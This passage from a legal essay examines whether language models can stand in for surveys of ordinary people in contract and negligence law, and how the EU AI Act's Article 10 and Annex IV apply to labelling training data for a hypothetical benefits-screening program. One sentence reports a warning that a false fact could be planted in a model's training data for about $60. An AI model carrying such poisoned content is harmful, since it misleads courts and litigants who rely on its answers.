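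That is a good argument for collecting evidence, but critics doubt that models can provide it. The only way to know whether a model's answers match people's is to ask people, and then the model adds little on the same question. A model that matches people on one subject also can't be trusted to match them on the next. Mistral Medium came closest to people in Arbel's negligence experiment, but Grok-4-Fast came closest in the consent experiment. Chatbots may also change the opinions they are supposed to measure. If enough tenants and landlords ask one about notice and are told "24 hours", that will become the common practice.

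James Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that no experiment can show that a language model interprets the law correctly, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply with an experiment on real contracts. They hid a negotiated term and asked lay people, practising lawyers and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% on terms that were unusual for the market.

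The experiment answers the objection for written contract terms, but not for reasonable care, where there is no hidden clause to uncover. The drop on unusual terms is also a concern, because courts are most likely to need help with unusual cases.

Opacity is harder to fix. Posner points out that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Developers also add hidden instructions and withdraw old versions. Harrington and Stillwell note that nobody can now repeat their early tests because the model versions they used are no longer available through the usual channels. A litigant who appealed a year after a ruling could face the same difficulty. Outsiders may also be able to influence the answers. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports a panellist's warning that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60.

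The results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. For the confession, switching from Claude to Gemini would have raised the average rating by about three points out of ten. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using models to find the ordinary meaning of a legal text highlights how many discretionary decisions the search involves, although supporters hope models will reduce judges' discretion. Rizner recommends in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that lawyers disclose their models and prompts, check important advice on several systems and consider naming a model in the contract.

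Arbel also wants courts to disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, and to let both sides test alternatives. But disclosing the final prompt doesn't reveal the others that a party tried and abandoned. A court could prevent parties from trying several prompts and reporting only one by fixing the models and the wording before anyone runs them.

Because language models give uniform answers, relying on them could systematically move decisions from juries to judges. A judge who asks a model a hundred times whether someone took reasonable care, and gets the same answer each time, may conclude that reasonable people could not disagree and that no jury is needed. Yet a survey might find people divided, as Jaeger's participants were over Dylan's precaution.

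Surveys can also cost much less than the figures Arbel cites. Patel and colleagues paid 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for under seven minutes of questions, so wages came to about $700 in total. A survey for a court would cost more, because experts have to design it and defend it against the other side. Models could reduce that cost by helping to draft the questions and find confusing ones, before a few hundred people answer the questions that matter to the case.

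## The EU AI Act's rules on labelling

A tool sold to European courts for deciding what counts as reasonable care would be "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover training data as well as the finished product, and specifically mention labelling. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027.

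The Act places these duties on the provider, the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use. Annotators have no duties of their own under the Act. A provider that hires a labelling company will probably need a written agreement on what information that company must supply, because the Act requires one with suppliers of services used in a high-risk system.

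### Which systems that judge people are high-risk

*Annex III* of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The table gives those most relevant to judging people.

| Area | Uses on the list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admissions, grading, detecting cheating in tests | Supervising an online exam |
| Employment | Filtering applicants, deciding promotions or dismissals, monitoring workers' behaviour | Rating police officers for promotion |
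| Public benefits | Evaluating eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | Screening housing benefit claims |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of reoffending or the reliability of evidence | A tool like COMPAS in a probation service |
| Justice | Helping judges to interpret facts and law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution | Drafting an arbitration award |

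The Act bans tools that predict offending solely from a person's profile or personality, so the law enforcement entry covers only predictive tools that also use other evidence. Content moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A program that checks clothing against a dress code would probably be high-risk in an office, where it monitors workers' behaviour, but not at a school gate, because the education entry covers pupils' misconduct only during tests.

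A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four situations in which this exemption applies: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances, reliability or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but legislators kept it in a simpler form, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces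 New Rules*.

Suppose a company sells councils a program that screens housing benefit claims. Claimants lose their entitlement if they have more than €10,000 in savings, have undeclared income or live with a partner. The company takes 10,000 old claims and has three annotators answer a factual question about each condition. If most of them answer yes to any question, the label is "not entitled". The annotators never see the benefit rules. The trained model gives each new claim a probability, and a caseworker makes the decision.

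The company couldn't claim an exception by arguing that its program only prepares the caseworker's assessment. The program evaluates people's finances, which is profiling, and the Act allows no exceptions for listed systems that profile people. A system like Smart Check is a harder case because it chose whom to investigate and did not evaluate eligibility, so it may not be on the list at all. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on such questions by February 2026, and it put out its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May.

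### Article 10 applied to the benefits program

Article 10, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, sets requirements for training, validation and test data. Paragraph 2 requires practices "appropriate for the intended purpose". These must cover, among other things, data preparation "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The company therefore has to manage how it labels claims and how it combines the annotators' answers. But Article 10 is what Kaplow calls a standard rather than a rule, because it sets no minimum number of annotators or level of agreement and doesn't require majority voting or any other method.

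The provider must also state its assumptions, particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The benefits company assumes that three factual answers together give the decision a caseworker would reach under the rules. In the dress-code experiment, that kind of assumption failed for all four codes. A company that trained on old decisions would assume that past caseworkers had decided correctly, and one that used re-arrest would assume that arrests reflect offending.

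The provider also has to look for bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against it. This applies especially if the system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they would if the company retrained the program on investigations the program had triggered. It is less clear whether labels that are too harsh on everyone count as this kind of bias. They don't discriminate, but wrongly refusing people housing benefit could still affect their fundamental rights.

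The company must also identify gaps in the data, such as bank statements missing from past claimants' files because no caseworker asked for them. More annotators reading the same files would not fill this gap.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 require the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. Claims from big cities might not suit a program sold to rural councils, and annotators in another country might have a different idea of what it means to live with a partner.

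A provider that doesn't use techniques involving the training of models has to meet these criteria only for its test data. It is less clear how this applies to a company that writes the benefit rules into a prompt for somebody else's language model, because the company has trained nothing itself but its system depends on a trained model. Either way, the labels it uses to test the system have to meet the criteria.

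### What counts as an error

Article 10 requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose". The Commission's summary of the article says that data must be "free of errors", without these qualifications.

Some errors are easy to define. If a bank statement shows savings of €14,000 and the annotators answer that the claimant has less than €10,000, the label is wrong even if all three agree. But if a claimant's boyfriend stays four nights a week, careful annotators can agree on every fact in the file and still disagree about whether the couple live together, and checking their work would not show which of them was wrong.

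"Free of errors" can still have a meaning here if "error" means a label that misstates what the provider set out to measure. If the provider wants to know how trained caseworkers would decide, and six out of ten would find that the couple live together, a label of 60% is correct.

A claimant could reply that the law determines entitlement, not a poll of caseworkers. If a court rules that four nights a week is not living together, any label that treats it as living together is wrong, even if every caseworker agreed on it, and the company should correct it. Where no court has ruled, a vote can't make the labels correct, but the company can ask the benefits authority for written guidance or keep the disagreement in the labels.

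Providers may be tempted to meet the requirement by deleting disputed examples. Suppose annotators disagree on 15% of claims, and the model is right about 95% of the undisputed claims and 65% of the disputed ones, judged by a later ruling on each. With every claim included, its accuracy is

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 65% = 90.5%

If the company deleted the disputed claims from its test data, it would report 95%. The data would look cleaner but would no longer represent the claims councils receive, so the company would break another requirement of the same paragraph.

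### Facts or violations: what the provider must disclose

The provider has to draw up technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents. The documentation includes the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them and, "where relevant", datasheets on the training data. The datasheets should cover where the data came from, how the provider selected it and the "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)".

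The benefits company might truthfully write that three trained annotators answered questions about each file, that it combined their answers by majority vote and that supervisors rechecked 5% of them. An inspector could not tell from this description that the annotators had never seen the benefit rules.

There is a good case that the Act requires more. The question put to annotators is a central part of any labelling procedure. Turning factual answers into a finding of "not entitled" also rests on an assumption about what the data measure. Article 10 requires the provider to formulate such assumptions, and Annex IV requires it to document them. Article 11 adds that the documentation must give authorities the information they need to assess compliance, in a "clear and comprehensive form", and an authority can't assess the labels without knowing what the annotators were asked.

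The company could answer that the text doesn't mention annotators' instructions or the wording of questions, though legislators could have asked for the exact questions. Annex IV requires a "general description" of the data sets and mentions labelling procedures alongside data cleaning, which suggests that an outline of the method is enough, without a copy of the questionnaire. Smaller companies can also use a simplified form.

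The case for disclosure is stronger because the short description leaves out the assumption most likely to make the program too harsh. The company could meet the duty by adding one sentence explaining that annotators reported facts without seeing the rules and that a program turned their answers into verdicts. The Act less clearly requires the company to supply the full questionnaire, although an authority might ask for it.

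Even on the stricter reading, the company would not have to publish any of this. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, so the benefits company would assess its own compliance. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the authority that supervises the market. *Data documentation*, a compliance guide for engineers, notes that Article 13 entitles councils that buy the program to some information about its data, but that article doesn't mention labelling questions either.

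Balagopalan and colleagues therefore go further than the Act by proposing to disclose the exact questions to anyone who uses a dataset or model. A council can require the questions, and a sample of the annotators' individual answers, as a condition of buying the program, without waiting for the law to change.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the changes law, and they took effect on July 27, 2026.

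| When the system first went on the market or into use | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| From December 2, 2027 | Immediately |
| Earlier, for private users such as employers | Only if its design changes significantly from that date |
| Earlier, for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |

The date of the first sale applies to every copy of the same model. If the benefits company sold its program to one council in November 2027, it could supply the same version to others in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply. A competitor whose first sale was in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

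The Omnibus left Article 10's requirements on labelling, assumptions and errors unchanged, but moved paragraph 5 to a new Article 4a and widened it. Paragraph 5 allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Article 4a extends this permission to the organisations that use these systems, and to providers and users of other AI. Anyone relying on it must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data once they have corrected the bias. The benefits company, for example, could use such data to check whether annotators had been harsher on disabled claimants.

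Much of the practical detail will come from technical standards, which are published specifications and not standards in Kaplow's sense. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The EU cited the first, on quality management, on October 14, 2026, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month. The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, was still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

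The dataset standard will probably deal with labels the most. James Davenport, who leads the European working group responsible for it, described an early version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). That version had a full chapter on annotations, separate from the one on raw data, with parts on removing bias from annotations and on deliberately corrupted annotations. The draft standard on bias also covered bias in annotations. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists "correctness" among the qualities the dataset standard will measure. If correctness is measured by how often labels match the majority, a provider could score well by discarding the disagreements that matter. A better standard would require providers to record the question, who answered it and each person's answer.

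People who want such a requirement may have to wait for a second edition. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft can skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. They would then address comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that the faster procedure covers the drafts on datasets and bias, and that critics think it weakens consensus. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

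### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 10 lets providers train on almost any lawful data if they manage it properly. Article 33 of France's March 2019 justice reform law, however, forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Anyone may still analyse the court decisions themselves.

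France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure and help litigants choose a favourable court. The ban is much easier to apply than Article 10, because a developer can remove the names without deciding what a correct judgment would be. It could also stop a model from relying on judges' surnames instead of the facts of the case, as one model did for the European Court of Human Rights.

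But the law also makes it harder to find out how far judges disagree. A French version of the bail research, for example, would have to compare judges' practices, which it forbids. Replacing the names with codes might not be enough, since someone would have to use the judges' identities to assign the codes. A developer can still calculate how often French courts grant a certain kind of claim, but not how much that varies from judge to judge.
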